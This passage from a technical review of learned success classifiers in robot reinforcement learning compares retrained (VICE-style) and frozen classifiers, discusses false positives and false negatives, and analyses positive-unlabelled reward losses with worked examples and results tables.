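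VICE uses the AIRL discriminator with f = log p, where p is the event's probability. This is correct when its odds match those of the best possible classifier, which are pE(s, a)/(pπ(s)·π(a|s)) for a state and action. VICE's odds are exp f(s, a)/π(a|s), so the two agree if exp f(s, a) = pE(s, a)/pπ(s).

Now suppose the success examples come from some reference distribution of states, p₀(s), with actions chosen uniformly, and that the user kept the cases in which the event happened. By Bayes' rule, pE(s, a) is then proportional to p(event|s, a)·p₀(s), and

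f(s, a) = log p(event|s, a) + log(p₀(s)/pπ(s)) + constant

So f recovers the log-probability of the event, up to a constant, only if the policy visits states in the same proportions as the reference distribution. Fu and colleagues take that distribution to be uniform and acknowledge that the connection is approximate because it ignores changes in the policy's state distribution. Once a policy has learned to reach the coaster, its state distribution is far from uniform. In the goal example, the difference between f at G and f elsewhere shrinks from 3.89 to 0 as the policy improves, even though the task hasn't changed. The discriminator corrects for how often the policy picks an action in a given state, but not for how often it reaches that state. VICE's p is therefore no more reliable as a success detector than the plain score.

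### Where the analogy breaks

In a GAN, the generator and discriminator are both networks, and the generator's output goes straight into the discriminator. The training algorithm can therefore calculate how each pixel should change to raise the discriminator's score, and from that how to adjust each of the generator's weights. A robot's policy outputs a movement, and the resulting camera image depends on friction, the shape of the mug and where the gripper touches it. The algorithm has no derivative for these physical effects. As *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* explains, GAIL rewards the policy for confusing the discriminator and uses reinforcement learning to maximise that reward.

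That reward is a single number for each step. It rates the visited state but doesn't show which way to move to improve it, so the policy has to try different actions and compare the results. A GAN's generator can change its output directly in the direction that raises the discriminator's score. If none of the policy's early attempts come close to the coaster, it may never reach it, however well the classifier recognises success.

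A policy also can't produce every distribution of states. Each attempt starts in the robot's initial state, and the mug has to cross the table. Ho and Ermon write this as a constraint on the occupancy measure, which requires the time spent in a state to equal the contribution from attempts that start there plus the flow from other states. A set of final states violates this constraint because it leaves out the start of each attempt.

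Suppose the arm needs at least 20 steps to reach the coaster and each attempt lasts 50. Even the best policy then spends only 60% of its time at G. If every success example shows G, the best classifier assigns G a score of 1/(1 + 0.6) = 0.625 and assigns 0 to every state on the way, so the scores never settle at 0.5. To spend 98% of its time at G, as in the goal example, the policy would need attempts of 1,000 steps. GAIL avoids this problem because its recordings include the expert's path to the goal, so at least one policy, the expert's own, can match them.

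This mismatch is partly useful in the retraining loop, because states on the way to the goal always score lower than the goal itself, so the policy is rewarded for getting there sooner. But the best classifier gives all of those states a score of 0, which makes log D minus infinity whether the mug is one centimetre from the coaster or at the far end of the table. The policy gets a signal for partial progress only because a real network is imperfect and gives similar images similar scores. If the classifier becomes too good at telling the two sets apart, that signal disappears.

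Using only the last state of each attempt as a negative excludes the earlier states from the comparison, so a policy that always finishes on the coaster can again match the distribution of the success examples. However, retraining then doesn't correct the classifier when it mistakes an earlier state for a success.

### Predicting future success directly

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, set out to estimate the probability that a policy will succeed in the future, without learning a reward first. They began by showing that success examples alone can't determine how likely a state is to be a success. If pU(s) is how often the user visits state s, Bayes' rule gives

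p(success|s) = pU(s|success) · pU(success) / pU(s)

The examples provide pU(s|success), but nobody records pU(s), because the user doesn't photograph every unsuccessful state. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that VICE and similar methods handle this by implicitly assuming that the user visits states as often as they occur in the robot's data.

In their example of how this goes wrong, a person usually puts things away on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. Suppose 80% of the success examples show the upper shelf and 20% the lower, while the robot's data has the opposite proportions. The density ratio is then 4 for the upper shelf and 0.25 for the lower, so the upper shelf looks 16 times better, although the objects are equally tidy on either shelf and the upper one may be much harder for the robot to reach.

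Their method, *recursive classification of examples*, trains a classifier C(s, a) on whether the task will be solved at some later time. If the positives were steps that lead to success, the negatives were all steps, and the positives had the right weight, the odds C/(1 − C) would equal the probability of future success. Nobody knows in advance which steps lead to success, so the algorithm uses the classifier's own prediction for the next step. Each update works as follows:

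1. The algorithm draws a success example, samples an action for it from the current policy, and trains the classifier on it with label 1 and weight 1 − γ.
2. It draws a recorded step from the replay buffer, samples an action for the state that followed, and computes the classifier's odds there, w.
3. It trains the classifier on the recorded step with label γw/(1 + γw) and weight 1 + γw.
4. It adjusts the policy to choose actions with a higher C.

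VICE would label every recorded step 0, but here the label depends on the odds of success at the next step. With γ = 0.99 and next-step odds of 0.5, the label is 0.495/1.495 = 0.33. If the next-step odds are 0, the label is 0. High odds therefore spread backwards from the goal, one step at a time, to the states that lead to the coaster, so the classifier serves as both the reward and the critic.

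This does not remove the dependence on the policy's visits. Minimising the loss at a single state gives odds of (1 − γ)·pE(s)/pB(s) + γw, where pB(s) is the state's share of the replay buffer. The first term, a density ratio, acts as the reward. For a policy that stays at G, the estimate nearly halves as the buffer fills with successes, from odds of 1.96 when G makes up half the buffer to 1 when it makes up 0.98. The odds can exceed 1 because the algorithm leaves out a constant, the overall probability of success, so they are at best proportional to a probability.

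Eysenbach and colleagues report that the method outperformed VICE, AIRL and several others on manipulation tasks, and solved some that none of the others could, such as picking up a hammer and knocking in a nail. It also worked in cases where the assumption about the user's visits did not hold. Their analysis treats the data as fixed, but a learning robot keeps adding to it. For users whose abilities differ from the robot's, they derive a second version designed for the worst possible pU(s).

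### Why the reward formula still matters

In theory, the rewards log D, log D − log(1 − D) and −log(1 − D) all stop driving changes to the policy once it matches the examples. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested whether the choice matters in practice. They kept the discriminator and the policy's training algorithm the same and changed only the function that turns the log density ratio, x, into a reward.

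They also searched for a better function. A language model combined pairs of existing formulas into new ones, written as short programs. The search trained a policy with each candidate on a simplified version of the arcade game Space Invaders, measured how closely the policy's behaviour matched the expert's, and kept the best candidates for the next round. After 200 candidates and three hours, the winner was

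r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

This formula gives an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and sigmoid(x) is D. On the game used for the search, it brought the policy 20% closer to the expert than −log(1 − D), the best existing formula, and raised the normalised score by 12.5%.

Chirra and colleagues then tried the formulas on other tasks, with ten expert demonstrations per task and 16 training runs for each result. On two other simplified arcade games, where attempts could end early, the new function did best, and log D and log D − log(1 − D) both did poorly. They think these two formulas gave mostly negative rewards, so the policies learned to end the game. On five simulated walking and reaching tasks, where every attempt lasted 1,000 steps, log D − log(1 − D) did slightly better than −log(1 − D), and its median was also slightly higher than the new function's. Which of the older formulas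 did best therefore depended on whether the policy could end an attempt early.

A fourth formula, −x·exp(x), also comes from a valid measure of the difference between two distributions, but it did poorly on both sets of tasks. In the goal example, for the policy that spends half its time at G, the formula gives −1.32 at G and +0.13 elsewhere, so the next update would push the policy away from the goal.

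Chirra and colleagues attribute the new function's success to how little it rewards bad behaviour. During training, most log density ratios lay between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2, where the policy was acting almost at random. At −2, −log(1 − D) still gives a reward of 0.127, or 18% of its value when the policy matches the expert. The new function gives 0.002, less than 1% of its value at a match. When they replaced it with simpler S-shaped curves that gave near-random behaviour more reward, the results got worse.

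This evidence comes from simulated tasks with full demonstrations, so it doesn't show which formula is best for success examples. With success examples, a curve that is nearly flat at low scores could be a bad choice, because an arm that starts far from the coaster needs a reward that rises noticeably with small improvements, as log D does. The ranking of the formulas also depended on how the discriminator was trained. Across the three arcade games, the new function beat −log(1 − D) under three of five methods for keeping the discriminator stable, but lost when the discriminator was trained without any such method or with a bonus for uncertain scores.

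## Robot experiments with retrained and frozen classifiers

Two Berkeley papers compared retrained and frozen classifiers on the same robot tasks. The first introduced VICE, which retrains the classifier, in 2018, and the second applied it to a real robot arm in 2019. Policies trained with VICE did better than those trained with frozen classifiers in most of these tests, often by a wide margin, but neither paper measured how much of the gain came from removing false positives.

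### VICE in simulation

Fu and colleagues used three simulated tasks. In Maze, a small mass had to travel through a maze to a goal, guided by an overhead image. In Ant, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. In Pusher, an arm with seven joints had to push a cylinder to a target. The user supplied 500 to 10,000 success examples per task, and each method had five training runs.

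The experiments compared VICE with two other rewards. The first came from a frozen classifier, trained with the same success examples as positives and states visited by a random policy as negatives. The second was the true binary reward, which is 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 elsewhere. It is an exact signal of success, which the other two methods can only estimate.

The table gives the average final distance to the goal, with the spread over the five runs in brackets. ALL requires success at every step, while ANY requires success at least once.

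| Task and request | VICE | Frozen classifier | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Maze, ANY | 0.23 (0.15) | 0.37 (0.21) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant, ALL | 0.64 (0.32) | 2.71 (0.75) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Ant, ANY | 0.62 (0.55) | 3.93 (1.56) | 1.01 (1.55) |
| Pusher, ALL | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |
| Pusher, ANY | 0.11 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

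VICE ended closer to the goal than the frozen classifier in all six rows. On Maze the gap is small compared with the spread, so five runs are only weak evidence of a difference. On Ant the gap is large. The robot started 3 metres from the goal, and with the frozen classifier it finished 2.71 metres away under ALL and 3.93 metres away under ANY, so under ANY it ended farther from the goal, on average, than it started.

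VICE also beat the true reward on Ant and Pusher, even though no classifier can be more accurate than the true reward. Fu and colleagues attribute this to *reward shaping*, which means giving the policy useful signals before it reaches the goal. Under the true reward, an ant that crawls 2 of the 3 metres gets 0, the same as an ant that hasn't moved, so the training algorithm learns nothing until some run reaches the goal region by chance. VICE's classifier can give a higher score to states that look more like the success examples, so the policy gets some reward for coming closer.

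The results fit this explanation. On Maze, where the policy evidently found the goal region without help, the true reward did best. On Ant, the true reward's results varied widely between runs, as one would expect if some runs happened to find the goal and others never did. Fu and colleagues also trained a Pusher policy on a hand-written reward that penalised the distance from the cylinder to the target, plus a fifth of the distance from the arm to the cylinder. VICE did about as well as this reward, which requires the cylinder's exact position and so would need extra sensors on a real table.

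But shaping also complicates the comparison with the frozen classifier. If VICE can beat a reward that has no false positives, some of its advantage over the frozen classifier may come from better guidance. On Pusher, all the frozen-classifier runs ended at nearly the same distance, 0.25 with a spread of 0.01. That could happen if the arm barely touched the cylinder in every run. It might have found a false positive elsewhere, or moving might not have raised its score, and the final distance can't be used to tell which.

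### Pushing, draping and shelving with a real arm

Singh and colleagues tested their off-policy version of VICE on three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book into an empty slot on a shelf. The user supplied 80 success examples for each task. The arm practised pushing for about 90 minutes, draping for four hours and shelving for three hours, and the trained policy then made ten attempts.

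The robot experiments compared four ways of training the classifier. The first kept it frozen. The second updated it during practice, but only on images that a person had checked (25 for pushing, 50 for draping and 75 for shelving). The third was plain VICE, which used every visited state as a negative. The fourth combined VICE with the human checks.

| Classifier | Pushing | Draping | Shelving |
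|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Updated on human labels only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE with human labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On draping, 50 images checked by a person worked as well as about 25,000 unchecked negatives from the policy. On shelving, 75 checked images were not enough, and VICE did better without any, possibly because the arm could fail to shelve a book in more ways than a person could label in 75 answers. On pushing, human labels alone did better, with a success rate of 60% compared with 0% for VICE.

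These percentages are rough. A policy with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten attempts about one time in ten, and six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Singh and colleagues also report no repeated training runs on the real arm, and repeating the training can change the outcome. In simulation, where they trained each method five times, VICE learned to open a cabinet door in some runs and failed in others.

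### Why VICE may have failed to push the mug

VICE's 0% success rate on the pushing task shows that retraining on policy negatives doesn't guarantee a usable reward, even on a task that looks easy. VICE may still be able to learn pushing, since it solved a similar mug task in simulation in all five runs with only 10 success examples.

In simulation, the mug had to end within 3 cm of the goal, while on the real arm it had to stand completely within the coaster. The simulated runs were also longer. In the version with human labels, a person checked an image every 25,000 steps, so a run with even one check was at least four times as long as the 6,200 steps on the real arm. Plain VICE might have succeeded on the real arm with more practice.

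In the combined method, the human labels can't have helped by exposing false positives, because any image the human rejects is already a negative. If the labels caused the improvement from 0% to 100%, they did so by adding at most 25 successes.

This suggests that the classifier in the failed run was too strict with real successes, or gave too little credit for approaching one. The confirmed images would help with both problems because they show the mug and gripper as they look during the robot's own attempts. Singh and colleagues conclude more generally that the human checks help to produce good rewards. They don't report what plain VICE's classifier scored highly or what the arm did instead of pushing the mug onto the coaster, so a false positive is still a possible cause of the failure, as is bad luck in a single run.

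### Better negatives or repeated retraining

Unlike the frozen classifier of 2018, VICE's classifier is retrained after every round, and it also gets much better negatives. A four-legged robot that moves its joints at random will probably stay near its starting point, so the frozen classifier would have received few failures from the rest of the floor. On Ant, VICE's classifier received 10,000 new states per round from wherever the policy had learned to go.

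A third condition would separate these two effects. After a VICE run, the experimenter could train a new classifier on all the policy negatives the run had collected, freeze it and train a new policy against it from scratch. If the new policy succeeded, a good set of negatives would be enough without changing the reward during training. If it found new false positives, that would be evidence for continued retraining. Neither Berkeley paper includes this condition. Singh and colleagues also don't say where their frozen classifier's negatives came from, so it is hard to judge how strong a baseline it was.

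The second difficulty is that these papers measure whether the policy succeeded, while the case for VICE rests on false positives, and a policy can fail without finding any. On the simulated door task, Singh and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward, given only for success. Both this reward and the frozen classifier failed in all runs but one. The true reward can't have false positives, so it most likely failed because the arm rarely opened the door by chance. The frozen classifier may have failed for the same reason.

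A policy can also improve despite many false positives, as the one trained on RoboReward did in the bowl experiment. The Berkeley results are good evidence that VICE can produce better policies than a poorly prepared frozen classifier, but much weaker evidence that it leaves fewer false positives.

### VICE as a baseline

Researchers have since compared new methods with VICE, as Eysenbach and colleagues did with recursive classification of examples. In *MURAL*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) ran VICE on seven simulated tasks: two mazes, pushing, picking up a ball, opening a door, walking through a maze on four legs, and moving an object with a robotic hand. They used 150 success examples for each task and trained each method five times. VICE was a strong baseline because they trained its policy with soft actor-critic and tuned its classifier settings separately for each task.

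Li and colleagues' own method, MURAL, also uses states the policy visits as negatives, but it scores rarely visited states differently. An ordinary classifier may confidently score these states as failures, while MURAL's classifier stays uncertain and gives them an intermediate score, which encourages the policy to explore. Li and colleagues plot success rates over time instead of listing them in a table, and they report that MURAL learned faster than VICE and often ended with better results than most of the other methods.

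The mazes show one way that VICE can fail. In the spiral maze, the agent can be just across a wall from the goal but still have a long way to go along the corridor. Li and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers led the agent into such dead ends. Its coordinates there resembled those in the success examples, so the score was relatively high, and every route to the real goal first passed through lower scores. The agent can get stuck this way even if the dead end scores below 0.5, as long as the score is higher there than anywhere nearby.

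A more direct test of this dependence on similarity divided one maze into a 16 × 16 grid and shuffled the coordinates, so that neighbouring squares no longer had similar coordinates. MURAL could solve this maze, but VICE could not. The shaping that helped VICE on Ant and Pusher therefore works only if states that look more like success are also closer to it in practice. Sliding a mug towards a coaster usually meets this condition, but a task in which the robot must first move away from the goal, for instance to walk around a table, may not.

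Li and colleagues also warn against relying on distances. Several older methods seemed to make progress by that measure, but their success rates showed that they were often stuck. Fu and colleagues had reported final distances in their main table, so an average of 0.64 metres on Ant may include runs that got close to the goal but never reached it.

The comparison doesn't include a frozen classifier, so it can't show whether retraining was worthwhile on these tasks. It does show that VICE's remaining failures were partly due to poor exploration, which more negative examples would not obviously fix.

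### A frozen classifier trained on near-misses

A designer who freezes the classifier can first train it on much better negatives than a random policy provides. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) did this for four industrial tasks at NVIDIA, in which a robot arm had to insert a peg into a board, a memory module into its socket, and two parts into a data-centre tray. The paper is mainly about letting an operator guide the arm by hand during reinforcement learning, and the classifier supplies the reward.

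The operator collects the classifier's data before the policy starts to learn. They steer the arm through short attempts and hold down a button while the part is correctly in place. The software labels images recorded while the button is down as successes and all others as failures. This gives about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task, or about seven and a half minutes of recording if the cameras run at the policy's rate of ten steps per second.

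The operator also creates failures that look almost like successes, such as leaving a part half inserted, seating it crookedly or touching the wrong memory slot. The classifier is trained on these near-misses along with the other images, and then stays frozen. The policy gets a reward of 1 when the classifier's score exceeds 0.85, and 0 otherwise. A high threshold rejects more doubtful cases but may miss some real successes.

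In 100 attempts per task, PAKT's trained policies succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. An earlier system, HIL-SERL, succeeded 85% to 100% of the time on the same tasks. It trained its success classifier the same way, so these differences are weak evidence about the reward. They come from how PAKT controls the arm and lets the operator correct it. Each method had five training runs on the memory task and only one on each of the other tasks.

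Johannsmeier and Narang say that the near-misses reduce false positives and make the reward considerably more reliable. That is plausible, but they don't report a false-positive rate, or results for a classifier trained without near-misses or one retrained during learning. Their results show that a frozen classifier can support a very reliable policy, but not how much the near-misses contributed.

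The working conditions probably helped as well. The arm starts each attempt holding the part, within 2 cm of a fixed position in each horizontal direction, and an attempt lasts at most 15 or 20 seconds. The policy begins with 20 demonstrations, and half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and later human corrections. The operator watches the training and takes over when the arm loses alignment or behaves badly. A policy in this setting has few chances to reach an unusual state that the classifier wrongly labels a success, and if it did, the operator could interrupt before the policy learned to repeat the behavior.

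The Berkeley arm practised under looser conditions, without demonstrations and with a person who only answered a question every few hundred steps. This may explain why a frozen classifier was good enough for PAKT but led to 0% success on every task in Berkeley.

### What other recent systems do

PAKT took its classifier method from HIL-SERL, which also trains the classifier before the policy. The experiments with the earlier SERL package also did not use VICE, and Luo and colleagues report perfect or near-perfect success after an average of 25 to 50 minutes of training per policy. These systems share much of their design, including the use of demonstrations, so their results are not independent pieces of evidence for freezing the classifier.

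PROGRESSOR keeps adjusting its reward model while the policy learns. The CRITICHACK experiments show the risk of leaving a reward model frozen when nobody corrects the policy. Robometer's training recordings were varied, but nobody had chosen them to cover pulling the wrong drawer, the near-miss that mattered in the cabinet experiment. A few photographs of the wrong drawer, labelled as failures, might have helped more than another thousand general recordings, although the experiment didn't test this.

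### Choosing between the two

The strongest argument for a frozen classifier trained on hand-collected data is that it can better separate near-misses from successes. Suppose the mug must stand completely on the coaster, and the policy often leaves it 5 mm over the edge, which looks almost the same as a success in images. VICE labels all of the policy's mug placements as failures, including the correct ones, so only the success examples distinguish the two. With hand-collected labels, every correctly placed mug is a positive and every overhanging one is a negative, so the boundary is much clearer.

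A frozen classifier is also easier to check and use. The designer can test it on new images before the robot moves, use the same score to end attempts, and compare two policies on the same reward. VICE's score shifts as the policy improves, so it can't serve these purposes.

The case for retraining is strongest when failures are hard to predict. An operator can think of a crooked memory module, but may not think of a gripper that blocks the camera or a cloth folded so that it looks draped from one angle. The policy reaches such states as it trains, and VICE uses them as negatives without any human work. This matters most when the robot has a lot of room to move, starts without demonstrations and practises for hours unattended.

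Because the two kinds of data address different mistakes, a designer could combine them. The hand-labelled near-misses would stay in the training set throughout, and the robot would regularly show a person its highest-scoring new images, as in the Berkeley experiments. Fifty checks per run would add only minutes to the work of collecting the first 4,500 images. The person would catch unexpected false positives, and confirmed successes would enter training with the right label. Human labels alone gave 0% on shelving, so a few dozen checks are sometimes too few, but that classifier did not start with thousands of carefully chosen near-misses.

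## When the policy's successes are labelled as failures

The share of wrong labels among VICE's negatives grows as the policy gets better. An untrained arm might knock the mug onto the coaster by accident in 10 of its first 10,000 images, so 0.1% of the negatives are mislabelled. Suppose that after some practice it gets the mug onto the coaster at step 30 of every 50-step attempt and leaves it there. Then 40% of the new negatives show a finished task and are mislabelled. Singh describes the loop as continuing until the policy's states are indistinguishable from the success examples, at which point almost every negative would be mislabelled.

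### How wrong labels change the reward

In the extreme case, the mug is on the coaster in every success example and every policy negative. A classifier that uses only the mug's position can't separate the two sets. The best it can do is score everything 0.5, which gives a loss of 2·log 2, or about 1.39, for each pair of one example and one negative. Training can then reduce the loss further only by making the classifier rely on incidental details of how the user took the photographs.

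Suppose the mug's handle points left in 60 of the 80 photographs, but in only half of the policy's successes. The best classifier scores a mug with its handle to the left at 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6 and one with its handle to the right at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 0.33. The loss falls from 1.39 to 1.32, and the policy gets a higher reward for turning the handle to the left, which is not part of the task. The classifier can lower the loss further by using shadows, scratches on the table and the exact position of the coaster. With enough of these details, it can recognise the individual photographs. Its score for the policy's successes then drops towards its score for failures, so the policy has little incentive to keep putting the mug on the coaster.

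### Removing the successes from the negatives

In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) noticed that GAIL worked well at first but tended to become unstable once the policy succeeded often. They suspected that false negatives were the cause and tested this in BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions and sees only the 7 × 7 block of squares in front of it. The discriminator received the instruction and a complete attempt, and the policy's only reward was the discriminator's score at the end of the attempt.

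Their test, *oracle filtering*, used the simulator's record of which attempts had succeeded to delete those attempts from the negatives. The policy never received this record as a reward, so it could benefit only through a better discriminator. They also varied the number of expert demonstrations. The largest set for each task was the number that a policy needed to exceed 99% success by copying the expert directly, and the smallest was 64 times smaller. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs:

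| Task | Demonstrations | Ordinary GAIL | Successes filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | about 2,000 | 52.3% | 99.5% |
| Go to an object | 125,000 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Pick up an object in a given place | about 5,500 | 60.4% | 98.2% |
| Pick up an object in a given place | 354,000 | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| Put one object next to another | about 3,900 | 26.9% | 66.7% |
| Put one object next to another | 250,000 | 94.9% | 97.4% |

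Filtering helped in every row, by 38 to 47 percentage points with the small sets and by at most 2.5 with the large ones. The pattern was the same for a task with a single fixed instruction, going to a red ball, where filtering brought a rise from 78.5% to 99.7% with the smallest set and from 99.4% to 99.8% with the largest. False negatives therefore hurt performance most when demonstrations were scarce, and even the smallest set here was about 25 times as large as the set of 80 photographs in the Berkeley experiments.

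Żołna and colleagues count a task as solved above 99%. By that standard, filtering solved two of their three tasks with an eighth of the demonstrations, though they write that it solved all three. On the third task, putting one object next to another, filtering reached 93.1% with an eighth of the demonstrations and 97.4% with the full set, so false negatives weren't the only obstacle.

Oracle filtering can only diagnose the problem, because anyone with a reliable record of success could use it as the reward. Żołna and colleagues also propose a remedy for policies that learn several tasks. They pair each of the policy's attempts with a different, randomly chosen instruction before using it as a negative. An attempt that fetched the green ball as instructed becomes an attempt to fetch the blue key, so it is correctly labelled a failure. Another discriminator learns to tell complete demonstrations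 from unfinished ones. With the smallest sets of demonstrations, the combination reached 96.5% to 98.9% on the three tasks. Someone training an arm on a single task would first have to invent others, such as putting the mug on a shelf.

In one of their variants, they added a discriminator that compared the policy's attempts with the expert's but didn't receive the instruction, so the policy's successes were negatives again. With the smallest set of demonstrations and no detector for unfinished attempts, this lowered success on the first task from 90.3% to 64.2%. In another variant, all the negatives were demonstrations with the wrong instruction, and the discriminator never trained on the policy's attempts. This removed the false negatives, but the policy apparently learned to exploit the discriminator. On the task of putting one object next to another, this variant reached only 53.1% with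 the full set of demonstrations, compared with 94.9% for ordinary GAIL. Adding the detector for unfinished attempts raised the variant's success to 99.6%. Leaving the policy's states out of training is therefore a poor way to avoid false negatives, because the classifier loses its protection against false positives.

AGILE, an earlier method that Żołna and colleagues discuss, is a milder version with the same drawback. It excludes only the policy's highest-scoring states from the negatives. These probably include most of the real successes, but also the false positives that most need correcting.

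### How far balanced batches help

Mislabelling has little effect with large sets of demonstrations because a real success still gets correct labels as well as wrong ones. This holds if half of each batch comes from the success examples, as in the procedure that Li and colleagues used. The best score at the goal state G is pE/(pE + pπ), and pπ can't exceed 1. With 98% of the success examples at G, the score there is at least 0.98/(0.98 + 1) = 0.495, however often the policy succeeds. A failure that never appears among the examples still has a best score of 0. At worst, mislabelling roughly halves the score of a success, so the policy still gets a higher reward for succeeding than for failing.

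I think this defence explains why adversarial imitation works even as its labels become steadily less accurate. But it treats all successes as one state, so it holds only if the classifier gives the policy's successes the same score as the user's examples.

If the examples show several kinds of success, each kind has its own floor, which can be much lower. Suppose 90% of the photographs show a book in the left slot of a shelf and 10% show it in the right slot, while the policy spends 60% of its time with the book in the right slot. The best classifier then gives the right slot a score of only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6) = 0.14, although the book is correctly placed.

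With few examples and a large network, the floor can disappear. In 1,000 balanced batches of 256 images, each of 80 photographs appears about 1,600 times, while each of 25,000 stored policy images appears about five times. The network can therefore memorise the photographs. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* that a reward model can then achieve a perfect score on its training data by recognising the expert's states and giving 0 to all others, even new successes.

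Xu and Denil measured this failure directly in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019). They trained GAIL on 50 demonstrations of a simulated arm lifting a toy banana and held out others. Throughout training, the discriminator classified the 50 demonstrations as successes but accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out ones, which showed the same expert doing the same task. This happened even though Xu and Denil had randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the images to make memorising harder.

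Visible differences between the examples and the robot's images have the same effect, even if the classifier memorises nothing. If the user took the photographs with the arm out of the way, and the gripper is always in view when the robot succeeds, the classifier can separate the two sets by the gripper alone, even before the policy has succeeded. The sets then have no images in common, and the classifier's optimal score for every policy state is 0.

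Confirmed successes from the robot's own attempts partly restore the lower limit on the classifier's score at the goal. Suppose the policy spends 40% of its time at the goal, and a person confirms 25 images, which join the 80 photographs and make up 24% of the positives. Even if the classifier can perfectly distinguish photographs from robot images, the score at the goal is now 0.24/(0.24 + 0.4) = 0.37 instead of 0. This suggests why even a few confirmed images could have rescued Singh and colleagues' mug-pushing task.

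### Treating the policy's states as unlabelled

*Positive-unlabelled learning* avoids the wrong labels by treating the policy's states as unlabelled instead of as failures. It assumes that a share η of them are successes and the rest are failures. An algorithm can then estimate the classifier's average loss on the failures without knowing which states they are.

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 states a policy visits are successes. Labelling all 1,000 as failures wrongly adds the loss from those 400 to the total. If the user's success examples look like the policy's successes, labelling 400 of the examples as failures would produce about the same loss. Subtracting that loss from the total leaves an estimate of the loss on the 600 real failures.

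In symbols, let R₁(E) be the average of −log D over the success examples, and let R₀(E) and R₀(π) be the averages of −log(1 − D) over the success examples and the policy's states. The estimated loss on the failures, weighted by their share of the mixture, is

(1 − η) · R₀(failures) = R₀(π) − η · R₀(E)

Adding the loss on the successes, weighted by η, gives the complete loss:

η · R₁(E) + R₀(π) − η · R₀(E)

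The left side of the first equation can't be negative, because it is an average of losses. The right side can be, since it is a difference between two estimates from limited data. A large network can exploit this. If it memorises the success examples and scores them close to 1, R₀(E) grows without limit, and the complete loss falls towards minus infinity. Xu and Denil therefore use a version that stops the difference from falling below a small tolerance, −β:

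η · R₁(E) + max(−β, R₀(π) − η · R₀(E))

This is equation 10 in their paper. Equation 11 is meant to restate it for GAIL, but η multiplies the term for the policy's states instead of the expert's. As written, the second part of that loss would push scores down on the success examples and up on the policy's states. This must be a mistake, since the derivation leads to equation 10, and Żołna, Novikov and colleagues also put η on the expert's term. An implementation should therefore start from equation 10.

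### The corrected score at the goal

Suppose again that 98% of the success examples are at the goal state G, and that the policy spends 40% of its time there. The loss at G contains −log D with weight 0.98η and −log(1 − D) with weight 0.40 − 0.98η. These weights add up to 0.40, so the best score is

D(G) = 0.98η / 0.40

The table compares this with ordinary training, in which all the policy's states are failures but the two classes have the same weights, η and 1 − η:

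| η used in training | Corrected score at G | Ordinary score at G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 (the true share) | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | No minimum without the clamp | 0.79 |

With the correct η, the classifier's score is 0.98 at the goal and 0.013 at every other state. Unlike the ordinary score, these scores estimate the probability that a policy state is a success. The goal's score also stays high as the policy improves, as long as η rises with the policy's share of successes.

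If η is too low, the method removes only part of the mislabelling. At η = 0.2, the goal scores 0.49, but other states score less than 0.01, so the reward is still highest at the goal.

Setting η too high is more dangerous. At η = 0.6, the weight on −log(1 − D) at the goal is 0.40 − 0.588 = −0.188, so raising the score there always lowers the loss. Clamping the whole difference at zero stops the loss from falling without limit, but it doesn't restore the right scores. A score of 0.9999 at the goal makes the difference so negative that the classifier can score everything else at up to 0.94 before the clamped term adds any loss. High scores everywhere then minimise the loss, and false positives go uncorrected.

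The method also depends on the success examples resembling the policy's successes, since it subtracts the former in place of the latter. η fixes only the proportion of policy states to accept. As Xu and Denil note, the classifier's tendencies determine which ones. If a fifth of the states show a mug properly on the coaster and another fifth show one hanging 5 mm over the edge, a classifier trained with η = 0.4 may well accept both.

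### Experiments with positive-unlabelled rewards

Xu and Denil tested the method on a simulated two-legged walker and on a simulated arm that had to lift a banana or stack one cube on another. The discriminator received camera images, while the policy received exact positions, so that differences in the results would come from the reward. The demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward, with 50 for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. Each method had five training runs.

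All the versions of GAIL came close to the expert on the walker. On lifting, GAIL failed to learn without randomly altered images. It did learn with them, but the version with the corrected loss learned faster and ended close to the expert. On stacking, ordinary GAIL began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The corrected version did much better but also fell short of the expert. In a lifting experiment with held-out data, the corrected discriminator accepted all the demonstrations throughout training and rejected the failures. As the policy improved, it also accepted more of the policy's attempts, as a success classifier should.

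Xu and Denil then used the same loss to protect a separate reward model. They had trained this model on states labelled with the true reward, and policies exploited it. The walker held a walking pose without moving. One arm dropped the banana while its gripper was out of the camera's view, and another blocked the view of the cubes. Xu and Denil trained a discriminator with the labelled states as positives and the policy's states as unlabelled, and they set the reward to zero wherever the discriminator's score was 0.5 or less. On the lifting task, the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. When they treated the policy's states as negatives instead, performance rose at first and then declined.

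This is perhaps the most useful result for someone who already has a frozen classifier. The frozen model classifies success, and the retrained discriminator only estimates whether the state is close enough to the labelled data for that classification to be reliable. A success that resembles the labelled ones can keep its full reward, even if the policy reaches it in every attempt. However, the labelled states came from policies at every stage of learning, from random movement to mastery, so they covered far more than a few photographs would.

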